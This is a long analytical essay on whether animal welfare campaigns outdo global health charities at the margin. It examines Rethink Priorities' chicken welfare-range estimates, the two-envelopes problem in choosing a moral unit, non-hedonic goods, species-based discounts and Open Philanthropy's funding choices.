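The Moral Weight Project sets the human welfare range at 1 in each of its models, and on that scale neuron counts have little effect on the average. A 20 per cent credence that animals have no welfare range at all would cut the estimates by a fifth, and Fischer has noted that even this falls short of a tenfold cut. The neuron model would need about 91 per cent of the weight to reduce a chicken's 0.332 to a tenth of its value.

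Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Simnegar's 2023 post, argued that this stability comes from the choice of unit. In Shulman's example, there is a 1 per cent chance that an elephant matters a million times as much as a fruit fly, and a 99 per cent chance that they matter equally. If the fly's value is always 1, the elephant is worth about 10,000 flies on average. If the elephant's value is always 1, the fly is worth 0.99 elephants, and it would still be worth a hundredth of an elephant if the chance of the millionfold difference were 99 per cent. Shulman added that the same method could make thermostats outweigh insects and electrons outweigh both. Because Rethink Priorities held the human value at 1, Shulman considered its conclusions "predetermined and uninformative".

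Grilo worked out what this means for chickens by giving a weight of one twelfth to the neuron ratio, which makes a human worth 389 chickens, and eleven twelfths to the project's median, which makes a human worth 3.01. If a chicken's value is fixed at 1, the weighted average makes a human worth about 35 chickens (389/12 + 11/12 × 3.01). If a human's value is fixed at 1, the average makes a chicken worth about 0.305 humans, so a human is worth about 3.3 chickens. Both calculations use the same weights and models. In the first calculation, Simnegar's 1,000 falls to about 86, and 100 falls to about 9.

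The puzzle resembles an older one about money. One of two envelopes holds twice as much as the other, and a player picks one at random. If the chosen envelope holds X, the other seems equally likely to hold half of X or twice X, which averages 1.25X, so the player should apparently swap. But the same argument favours swapping back. Brian Tomasik set out the version for animals in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering. He thinks it has no solution when the uncertainty is moral, because different moral theories have no common unit.

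Grilo proposed using a geometric mean, which gives the same ratio whichever animal serves as the unit. In this example, a human would be worth about 4.5 chickens. Shulman replied that such a method can give absurd results even though its answer doesn't depend on the unit. If twelve measures were used to compare the mass of humanity with the mass of one person, and eleven of them were mass per head, the geometric mean would put the two within a factor of ten.

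Fischer replied more broadly to Shulman that a larger brain might make more intense pain possible but also less necessary, because a clever animal has other ways to avoid harm. Counting all such hypotheses, Fischer thought elephants and flies might differ by a few orders of magnitude in expectation, but probably not by five or six. Fischer also wanted a method that no improbable hypothesis could dominate just by positing the largest difference. If the fly is the unit, however, hypotheses on which flies feel more than elephants cannot offset Shulman's, because a theory that makes an elephant worth a millionth of a fly adds almost nothing to the average, while one that makes it worth a million flies adds a great deal. Fischer's answer is therefore a reason to reject that way of averaging, but using the human as the unit still needs a defence.

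St. Jules offers one in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024). People value their own experiences directly, and everything they understand about welfare comes from those experiences. When they wonder about a chicken, they are asking how closely its experiences resemble ones they already know. They should therefore hold human welfare constant and let the chicken's vary. Simnegar accepts this argument and acknowledges that readers who reject it may not accept comparing chickens with humans either.

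Derek Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explained why the choice of unit matters. In the money puzzle, X is the smaller amount in one case and the larger in the other, so the player averages in a unit that changes size. Human pain does not change in this way. A person's migraine would hurt just as much after they learned the true ratio of human to chicken suffering. Shiller also argued that Tomasik's version of the problem does not apply to the project, because the project assumes a single moral theory, hedonism. Its models differ on how brains and behaviour indicate feeling, which is a question of fact.

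This defence works if neuron counts are evidence of how strongly a chicken feels, but not if they are part of a theory of what matters, on which the same felt pain counts for more in a bigger brain. The value of human pain would then depend on which theory is true. Shulman's hypothesis seems to be at least partly such a theory, since it ties value to the number of computations that a reward or punishment adjusts. St. Jules finds the hypothesis very improbable, because the brain makes these adjustments unconsciously and blocking them need not change how anything feels at the time. Shulman also worried about treating a vast, integrated AI mind as having a millionth of the welfare of the same machines working separately. Shiller would not extend the project's method to non-biological systems, and urges caution about animals very distant from humans.

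The user titotal tested Shiller's argument with aliens. A human and an alien have two companions, one from each species, and can rescue only one of them. Each thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other species has a tenth as many neurons as their own, a 50 per cent chance that it has the same number, and a 25 per cent chance that it has ten times as many. Each calculates that the other species is worth about three times as much as their own, so each tries to save the companion from the other species. Since the two are in the same position, titotal concluded that the reasoning must be wrong. Lukas Finnveden added the case of a person who has forgotten what any experience is like. This person might accept a penny to help a human instead of an alien, then regain human experience and pay two pennies to switch back, losing a penny for certain.

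Shiller replied that the human and the alien have different evidence, because each knows only their own experience from the inside. He also argued that nobody can think an alien equally likely to have half or double the human value, whatever the human value is, without either favouring aliens from the start or assigning probabilities that cause other problems. St. Jules noted that humans have never been in the forgetful person's position. These replies seem good enough for a choice between hens and people, since humans are making the comparison and have only human experience to start from. But the choice of unit does not determine the probabilities, which depend on what one believed about animal feelings before looking at the models.

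### Choosing the models and their weights

Nick Laing pressed this point in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024), which identifies four decisions that each favoured animals, some by a factor of ten or more. Laing did not argue that any of them was wrong. But the researchers had been animal advocates or were at best neutral, and Laing found none who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight. Grilo took middle values for Laing's suggested corrections, which together cut the welfare ranges by a factor of about 390. This lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of chicken campaigns from 1,510 times that of GiveWell's charities to 3.9 times. The same cut would lower an estimate of 100 times to about 0.26 times.

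Fischer replied that what matters is whether the decisions were mistaken, and asked why a different team would conclude that chickens feel pain much less intensely. That is a fair challenge to a critic of any one decision, but it does less to answer the worry that several defensible decisions all push the results in the same direction. Having a second team do the work would be a better test, as a commenter on *Someone should commission new moral weights work in the next year* suggested, because it involves so many judgement calls.

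The 2024 book has drawn similar criticism. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objected that its main model records only whether an animal has a trait, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social despite the difference in their social lives. Brobin expected more sophisticated animals to lead by more if the model used 5,000 traits instead of 48. The team also chose the models, traits and weights by judgement, and other experts might have chosen differently. Applying a logarithm or an exponential to the scores would also change the results enormously.

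Fischer agreed with all of these limitations but noted that correcting them would move the estimates in different directions. Correcting for a lack of research would raise the estimates for fish, while grading traits by degree would lower some others. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense only alongside general arguments that species probably differ little under hedonism, and a policy of minimising differences that nobody can justify. This comes close to Shulman's description of the project, although Fischer defends the starting presumption that Shulman rejects. The one-third figure partly results from that presumption, so it cannot be independent evidence for it.

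Grilo's reply to Brobin shows how much the choice of scale matters. Raising the ratio of neuron counts to the power 0.188 reproduces the book's welfare ranges fairly well, but Grilo considers powers anywhere from 0 to 2 reasonable. A chicken's welfare range would equal a human's at a power of 0 and be less than one 150,000th of it at a power of 2. The table applies this and the other alternatives to three of the multiples.

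| Assumption | Chicken's weight (human = 1) | Starting from 1,000 | Starting from 100 | Starting from 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' median | 0.332 | 1,000 | 100 | 35 |
| Grilo's example, geometric mean | 0.22 | 670 | 67 | 23 |
| 10 per cent chance of sentience | 0.037 | 110 | 11 | 4 |
| Grilo's example, chicken held at 1 | 0.028 | 86 | 9 | 3 |
| Neuron count alone | 0.0026 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
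| Neuron ratio squared | 0.0000066 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |

Expected-value reasoning can show how much a donor's beliefs would have to change before a different choice became better. A donor who accepts the human unit and starts from a multiple of 100 would need to be almost certain of one of the last two rows before switching, because even a small chance of the first keeps the average above 1. This supports Simnegar against critics who think uncertainty alone is a reason to ignore animals.

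Averaging across models cannot supply the probability that each model deserves, however. One reader of Fischer's book illustrated the problem with the example of a poll asking seven-year-olds what power of distance gravity varies with. The correct answer is −2. If 60 per cent choose −2, 20 per cent choose −20 and 20 per cent choose −200, the average is −45.2. The calculation is correct but provides no evidence about gravity, because the children had no way of knowing the answer. Researchers know more about chickens than these children know about physics, but they have no test that would show whether a model deserves a probability of 10 per cent or 60 per cent. When the probabilities are this arbitrary, a multiple of 1,000 or 100 mostly reflects the choice of probabilities.

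Some critics of the weights favour more animal funding anyway. The project did not persuade Shulman, but he still preferred animal work at the margin to Open Philanthropy's other grants in global health and wellbeing, because animal work is so neglected. Open Philanthropy provided a huge share of the world's funding for the most effective farm animal work and only a small share of global aid. This argument for giving the next dollar to animals does not depend on a welfare range of one third. It also weakens as animal funding grows, so it supports an increase more clearly than the majority share that Simnegar wanted.

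## Non-hedonic goods and discounts for species

Two further objections accept the estimates of what chickens feel. One is that human welfare includes love, knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure, so a year of human life is worth more than the pleasure in it. The other is that a unit of welfare counts for more in a human than in a chicken. In the 2023 post, Simnegar argued that animal welfare still comes out ahead even if pleasure and pain are only 1 per cent of what matters, or if human welfare counts for 100 times as much.

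### One formula for both objections

The two objections fit into a single formula:

new multiple = old multiple × h ÷ s

Here h is the share of human welfare that consists of pleasure and pain, and s is how many times more a unit of welfare counts in a human than in an animal. The formula assumes that animal welfare consists entirely of pleasure and pain. If pleasure and pain make up a tenth of human welfare, total human welfare is ten times what a hedonist would count, so a chicken's pain is a tenth as large relative to that total.

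| h | s | Starting from 1,000 | Starting from 100 | Starting from 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 333 | 33 | 12 |
| 10% | 1 | 100 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 33 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0035 |

Simnegar is right that, starting from a factor of 1,000, either discount alone leaves animals ahead by a factor of ten, but both together put global health ahead by the same factor. Simnegar recognised that the objections could combine, and gave the example of 1 per cent with a species discount of ten, which gives an exact tie.

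But 1,000 is an average over past campaigns. If we start from 100, the figure Simnegar allows for the next dollar, either discount alone makes the two causes equal. If we start from the 35 in Rethink Priorities' calculator, either one puts global health ahead. So the claim that neither objection is enough fails for a funder deciding where to give the next dollar. Simnegar came closer to acknowledging this in a 2024 comment, which put the species discount needed to favour global health at between 100 and 1,000, depending on the analysis. The argument then depends on whether anyone can reasonably hold views this extreme.

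### How much of welfare is pleasure and pain

Simnegar suspected that doubts about hedonism explained Open Philanthropy's priorities. Alexander Berger, then its co-chief executive, had said that hedonism "doesn't seem very compelling to me". He also wrote, in reply to a critic who wanted more spending on mental health, that most plausible arguments for hedonism end up as arguments for the dominance of farm animal welfare. These remarks show that he put h below 100 per cent, but not whether it was nearer 90 per cent or 1 per cent.

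In Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, Fischer argues that replacing hedonism with another theory would probably change the gap between human and animal welfare ranges by less than a factor of ten. He considers a theory on which things like friendship, knowledge and meaningful work are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure. He imagines Tortured Tim, who has many of these goods but is in extreme physical pain.

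Suppose that pleasure and pain run from −50 to +50, and that Tim, who is being tortured, is at −50. Fischer thinks Tim is still badly off overall, because it would make no sense for him to choose, for his own sake, an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner. Non-hedonic goods must therefore add less than 50 points, so the whole range is less than 150 points, or 1.5 times the hedonic range. But torture might destroy some of these goods, such as autonomy. If it destroys half of them, the full set could be worth 100 points, which would make the whole range twice the hedonic range. Non-hedonic bads, such as being violated, might add another 100 points and make it three times the hedonic range.

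Fischer thinks tripling is already generous, and raises the factor to ten only to be cautious. Tripling corresponds to an h of one third, which is why Rethink Priorities says rejecting hedonism might reduce its animal estimates by about two thirds, but not much more.

The argument depends on the judgement about Tim. Fischer has put the case to committed believers in non-hedonic goods, and some insist that Tim's life is well worth living even under torture. He suspects they are confusing a meaningful life with one that is good for the person living it. One reader imagined Tim with frostbite at the North Pole, among lifelong friends and about to fulfil a promise to his grandfather, and thought Tim might be well off at that moment. Fischer replied that if this is a close call, non-hedonic goods are still not many times as important as pain. That is a good reply, but it does not persuade someone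 who finds Tim's life clearly excellent.

Another reader considered pleasure instead of pain, noting that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them perfect bliss in an illusory world, even if their real life were only moderately pleasant. Fischer said this fits his estimate. If perfect bliss is worth 100 points and the full set of other goods is worth 200, a real life with 25 points of pleasure and half of the other goods scores 125, more than the machine's 100. The reader answered that an ordinary life may contain much less than half of the possible non-hedonic good. Nobody has a way of measuring this share, but if it is a tenth and refusing is still right, the full set must be worth more than 750 points, and h is below about 12 per cent. If it is a hundredth, h is below about 1.3 per cent.

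Simnegar's multiple faces a further difficulty, because Fischer's bound applies to the whole welfare range, while a charity that prevents a death provides ordinary years of life. On Grilo's 2023 pain weights, which the figure of 1,000 relies on, the pleasure in an average year is worth about one 300,000th of the human range. If the love, friendship and achievement in that year just made up for one day of excruciating pain, they would be worth about 410 times as much as the year's pleasure, and the multiple would fall from 1,000 to about 2.4. If they made up for only an hour of such pain, it would fall to about 55. Both assumptions are consistent with Fischer's view of Tim, because these goods would still be far from outweighing a year of torture.

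Counting non-hedonic goods would change Rethink Priorities' lower multiples much less. Its November 2023 report valued a year of excruciating pain at 60 to 150 DALYs, so goods that made up for a day of that pain would add at most about 40 per cent to the value of a healthy year. This would reduce the report's multiple from about 60, but it would stay above 40.

### Evidence from people in pain

Simnegar cited several findings to show that people in severe pain do not treat it as a minor part of welfare. Extreme pain or discomfort reduces health-related quality of life by 41 per cent. The loss is 39 per cent for nerve damage caused by diabetes and 85 per cent for pain that persists after failed back surgery. Researchers measure these losses on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. They typically set the values by asking people how much life they would give up, or what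 risk of death they would accept, to avoid a condition.

Patients with chronic pain in their muscles and joints faced a choice of the second kind. They preferred a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of death and an 80 per cent chance of a cure to living on with their condition. Someone who accepts that gamble values life in pain at no more than 80 per cent of life in full health. Simnegar also noted that cluster headaches are associated with greatly increased suicidality. This suggests that some pain can make life seem not worth living, but doesn't provide a figure for h.

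The quality-of-life figures count against an h of 1 per cent. Rethink Priorities' scale is symmetrical, with full health at the top. If h were 1 per cent, pain could remove at most 2 per cent of the value of a healthy year, by taking a person from the greatest pleasure to the worst pain. A loss of 41 per cent would require an h of at least 20 per cent, and the patients' gamble would require at least 10 per cent. But these minimums hold only if the whole loss consists of felt pain. Severe pain also keeps people from working and seeing friends, which a non-hedonist counts as separate losses. If those made up nine tenths of the 41 per cent, an h of about 2 per cent would fit the evidence.

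The same findings cast doubt on the figure of 1,000. On Grilo's 2023 weights, an hour of disabling pain cancels out 100 hours of ordinary waking life, so little more than an hour of such pain a week would leave a life with no net value. People who put the loss from extreme pain at 41 per cent evidently think life keeps much of its value. Unless they had only milder pain in mind, they give severe pain far less weight than Grilo did.

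Simnegar also cited a poll in a Facebook group for effective altruists, which asked how much happiness would make up for a day of drowning in lava. Most respondents would have given up years of extreme good to avoid it, and nearly a third said no amount of happiness could compensate. The respondents were self-selected and were imagining both the pain and the happiness. One said that the prospect of bliss didn't arouse much desire in them, and that they would probably have answered differently about a single minute. The poll mainly compares pain with happiness, so it provides little evidence about the value of friendship or knowledge. An answer of "no amount" conflicts with Rethink Priorities' assumption that equal pleasures and pains cancel out.

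Simnegar also argues from an imaginary world where hundreds of people are drowning in lava and one person enjoys extreme love, knowledge and friendship. If h is 0.1 per cent, that person's non-hedonic goods can be worth 999 times the greatest possible pleasure, so the world is good overall, which most people would find absurd. But even if h is one third, Rethink Priorities' figure, one person's perfect friendships could outweigh the suffering of two people in lava, and under hedonism enough mild pleasures could outweigh it too. The absurdity seems to come partly from adding up welfare across people at all, which Simnegar's case for animals also relies on.

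All this evidence is about how bad pain is, but GiveWell's top charities mostly prevent deaths. A child who survives malaria may gain decades of friendship and achievement, and h matters because those goods are part of the benefit. It would matter much less when comparing hen campaigns with palliative care for people, since both mainly relieve pain. Rejecting hedonism therefore strengthens the case for saving lives more than it strengthens the case for human causes in general.

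A donor who is unsure about hedonism faces the two envelopes problem again. Suppose they think h is equally likely to be 100 per cent or 1 per cent. If they hold the value of a human year constant, the average multiple falls from 1,000 to 505. If they hold the value of a given pain constant, a human year becomes worth about 50 times as much on average, and the multiple falls to about 20. Shiller's defence of the Moral Weight Project does not settle which value to hold constant, because it relied on the project's assumption of a single moral theory.

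### Counting human welfare for more

Simnegar knew of no property that could justify counting a human's welfare 1,000 times as much as an animal's. For each property they considered, they described people who lack it and still matter greatly. Infants are not much more intelligent than adult chickens. Terminally ill children and people with severe mental disabilities may never become more intelligent than an adult pig. If Danes turned out to descend from a different hominid species, nobody should care 1,000 times less about them. People who are mute or uncreative also matter.

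These cases show that no single property on the list is necessary for full moral concern, but either human ancestry or a developed human mind could still be sufficient. The imagined Danes have ordinary human minds without human ancestry, infants are human but lack developed minds, and chickens have neither property. A rule that accepts either property looks contrived, though, unless something explains why both should matter.

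The philosopher Shelly Kagan has tried to provide such an explanation, most fully in the 2019 book *How to Count Animals, more or less*. Kagan bases the hierarchy on mental capacities instead of species. Persons, who can reason, plan and think of themselves as existing over time, have the highest status. Animals have lower statuses that depend on their capacities, and the same amount of welfare counts for more in a being of higher status. The Danes would be persons, and a healthy infant will become one. Some children will never become persons, but Kagan suggested in a 2016 article that it matters that they, unlike chickens, could have been.

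Kagan also argues from fairness. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. A mouse has far less welfare than almost any person, so if mice and people have equal status, this principle seems to require enormous sacrifices for mice. Kagan finds that unacceptable and concludes that a mouse's claims must count for less.

The philosopher David DeGrazia replied that what someone might have been has no bearing on their status now, just as a kicker gets no points for a field goal he might have scored. DeGrazia also compared two infants with equally severe impairments and doubted that one matters more because only that one could have been a person. The idea would also give dogs a higher status if genetic enhancement could one day turn them into persons, even if nobody enhanced them. Kagan had admitted that he was not confident the idea could be defended. As for the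 mice, a utilitarian can avoid the problem by giving no priority to the worse off.

Ranking species by their capacities also risks ranking people by ability. Kagan answers that a workable morality would recognise only a few broad levels of status, with ordinary people all on the same one. Jeff Kaufman also gives a practical reason for treating all people as morally equal, which is that ranking them has such a terrible history. He doesn't think this reason extends to all creatures, so it leaves the status of chickens open.

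Rethink Priorities calls hierarchicalism "very hard to defend" and points to the many critical reviews of its most systematic defence, presumably Kagan's book. Fischer himself is less dismissive. He told Kaufman that he had a forthcoming book defending hierarchicalism, and that someone who wants very different numbers needs reasons beyond welfare, such as rights or special ties to other humans. The objections to Kagan are serious, but they do not show that every hierarchy is arbitrary. Kagan's argument also does not establish how steep the hierarchy should be, and a discount by a factor of two would barely affect Simnegar's case.

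### The comparison with racial preference

In a 2024 comment, Simnegar gave hierarchicalism about as much weight as the idea that "Aryan" interests should always take priority over those of other people. Nick Laing found the comparison repugnant and thought it was insensitive to the victims of Nazism, distracted from the argument and gave critics of effective altruism an easy target. He also argued that people of all races have the same kind of experience, while species differ in brain size, behaviour and mental complexity, which gives at least some reason to rank them.

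Simnegar was sorry to have upset people but defended the analogy, saying it was aimed only at views that give animals vastly less weight solely because of their species. Simnegar said that mental complexity, brain size and behaviour "can and should" affect the welfare range. Laing agreed that species alone is no justification, but doubted that anyone in the discussion had claimed otherwise.

With that restriction, the analogy makes a fair point about group membership alone. It doesn't address Kagan's view that mental capacities can affect both how much welfare a being has and how much each unit of that welfare counts. Simnegar's clarification allows only the first effect, and under hedonism most of the differences Laing had in mind would be left out of the calculation. The analogy also concerns an absolute priority, in which the smallest human interest outweighs any animal interest. A discount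 by a factor of ten or 100 is a much weaker claim and needs a separate answer.

### The appeal to intuition

Many people trust their intuition that helping humans matters more than helping chickens over any argument about welfare. Simnegar shared the intuition, but noted that effective altruists had revised others just as strong. For example, many people feel that saving a child drowning in front of them is better than giving $10,000 to a malaria charity. Simnegar asked whether an intuition should be enough to offset a thousandfold difference.

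A survey that gives some idea of the intuition's size asked how many animals of various kinds equal one adult human in moral value. The median answer for chickens was about 500, or about 1,000 including people who would not name a finite number. Using 500 instead of the roughly three chickens per human implied by Rethink Priorities' median reduces a multiple of 1,000 to about 6, and one of 100 to about 0.6. However, the survey did not specify whether to compare whole lives or equal periods of time, which matters because a chicken's life is far shorter than a person's.

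Simnegar offered the choice between 50,000 hens and one person's lifetime of love and friendship as a way to make the case without formal philosophy. Besides the estimate of one third, the argument requires only that reducing extreme suffering can sometimes take priority over goods like love and friendship, and that an animal's suffering is not overwhelmingly less important than a human's.

The words "sometimes" and "overwhelmingly" leave the same two quantities, h and s, unspecified. Suppose a year of suffering takes up as much of a hen's range as a year of good life takes up of a person's. The hens' benefit then equals about 16,700 human years, or roughly 280 times a 60-year life. With an h of 10 per cent and an s of ten, the advantage falls to about 2.8 times. Someone could therefore accept all of Simnegar's informal premises and still reject the conclusion that the gap spans orders of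 magnitude.

Rethink Priorities has a more general argument against rejecting results because they favour animals. In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer considers how people should react if research suggested that chickens and humans had equal welfare ranges. The finding would affect where people should send money only when combined with a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and facts about what money can achieve, and any of these might be wrong. Denying the finding because its consequences are unwelcome would be like denying that people die of preventable diseases in order to avoid a duty to help them.

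He also distrusts intuitions about how intensely animals feel, because nobody can check them against the truth, as forecasters can with their predictions. People may mistake the greater variety of human feelings for greater intensity. They may also think less of animals they regard as food. In a 2011 experiment by Bratanova and colleagues, participants read about a marsupial from Papua New Guinea. Those who learned that people hunted it for food judged it less capable of suffering and less deserving of moral concern than the others did.

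This is a strong defence of the welfare ranges but a weaker one of Simnegar's conclusion. Fischer says that anyone troubled by the practical results should look first at utilitarianism, so a critic can accept the estimates and still reject the conclusion. Judgements about h and s are also moral, and measuring chickens could not replace them. Simnegar relies on moral judgements too, in the cases of the infants and the people in lava, and so cannot dismiss the intuition that humans come first merely because it is an intuition.

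### Questions the funder has not answered

Simnegar's first two questions to Open Philanthropy, repeated in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, amount to asking for h and s. Berger's remarks imply that h is below 100 per cent, but neither he nor Oehlsen gave a figure for either quantity. Open Philanthropy may not have had figures, since Berger has described what it is trying to maximise as "under-theorized". Simnegar's third question was what would make Open Philanthropy put animals first. Oehlsen gave conditions for changing the allocation but did not say which moral views would meet them.

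Open Philanthropy could reach its estimate of a gap within one order of magnitude without extreme values of h and s. With Oehlsen's allowance for marginal returns, an h of one third and an s of about seven would reduce Simnegar's estimate of 1,000 to roughly ten. Even then, the next dollar would do about ten times as much good if spent on animals.
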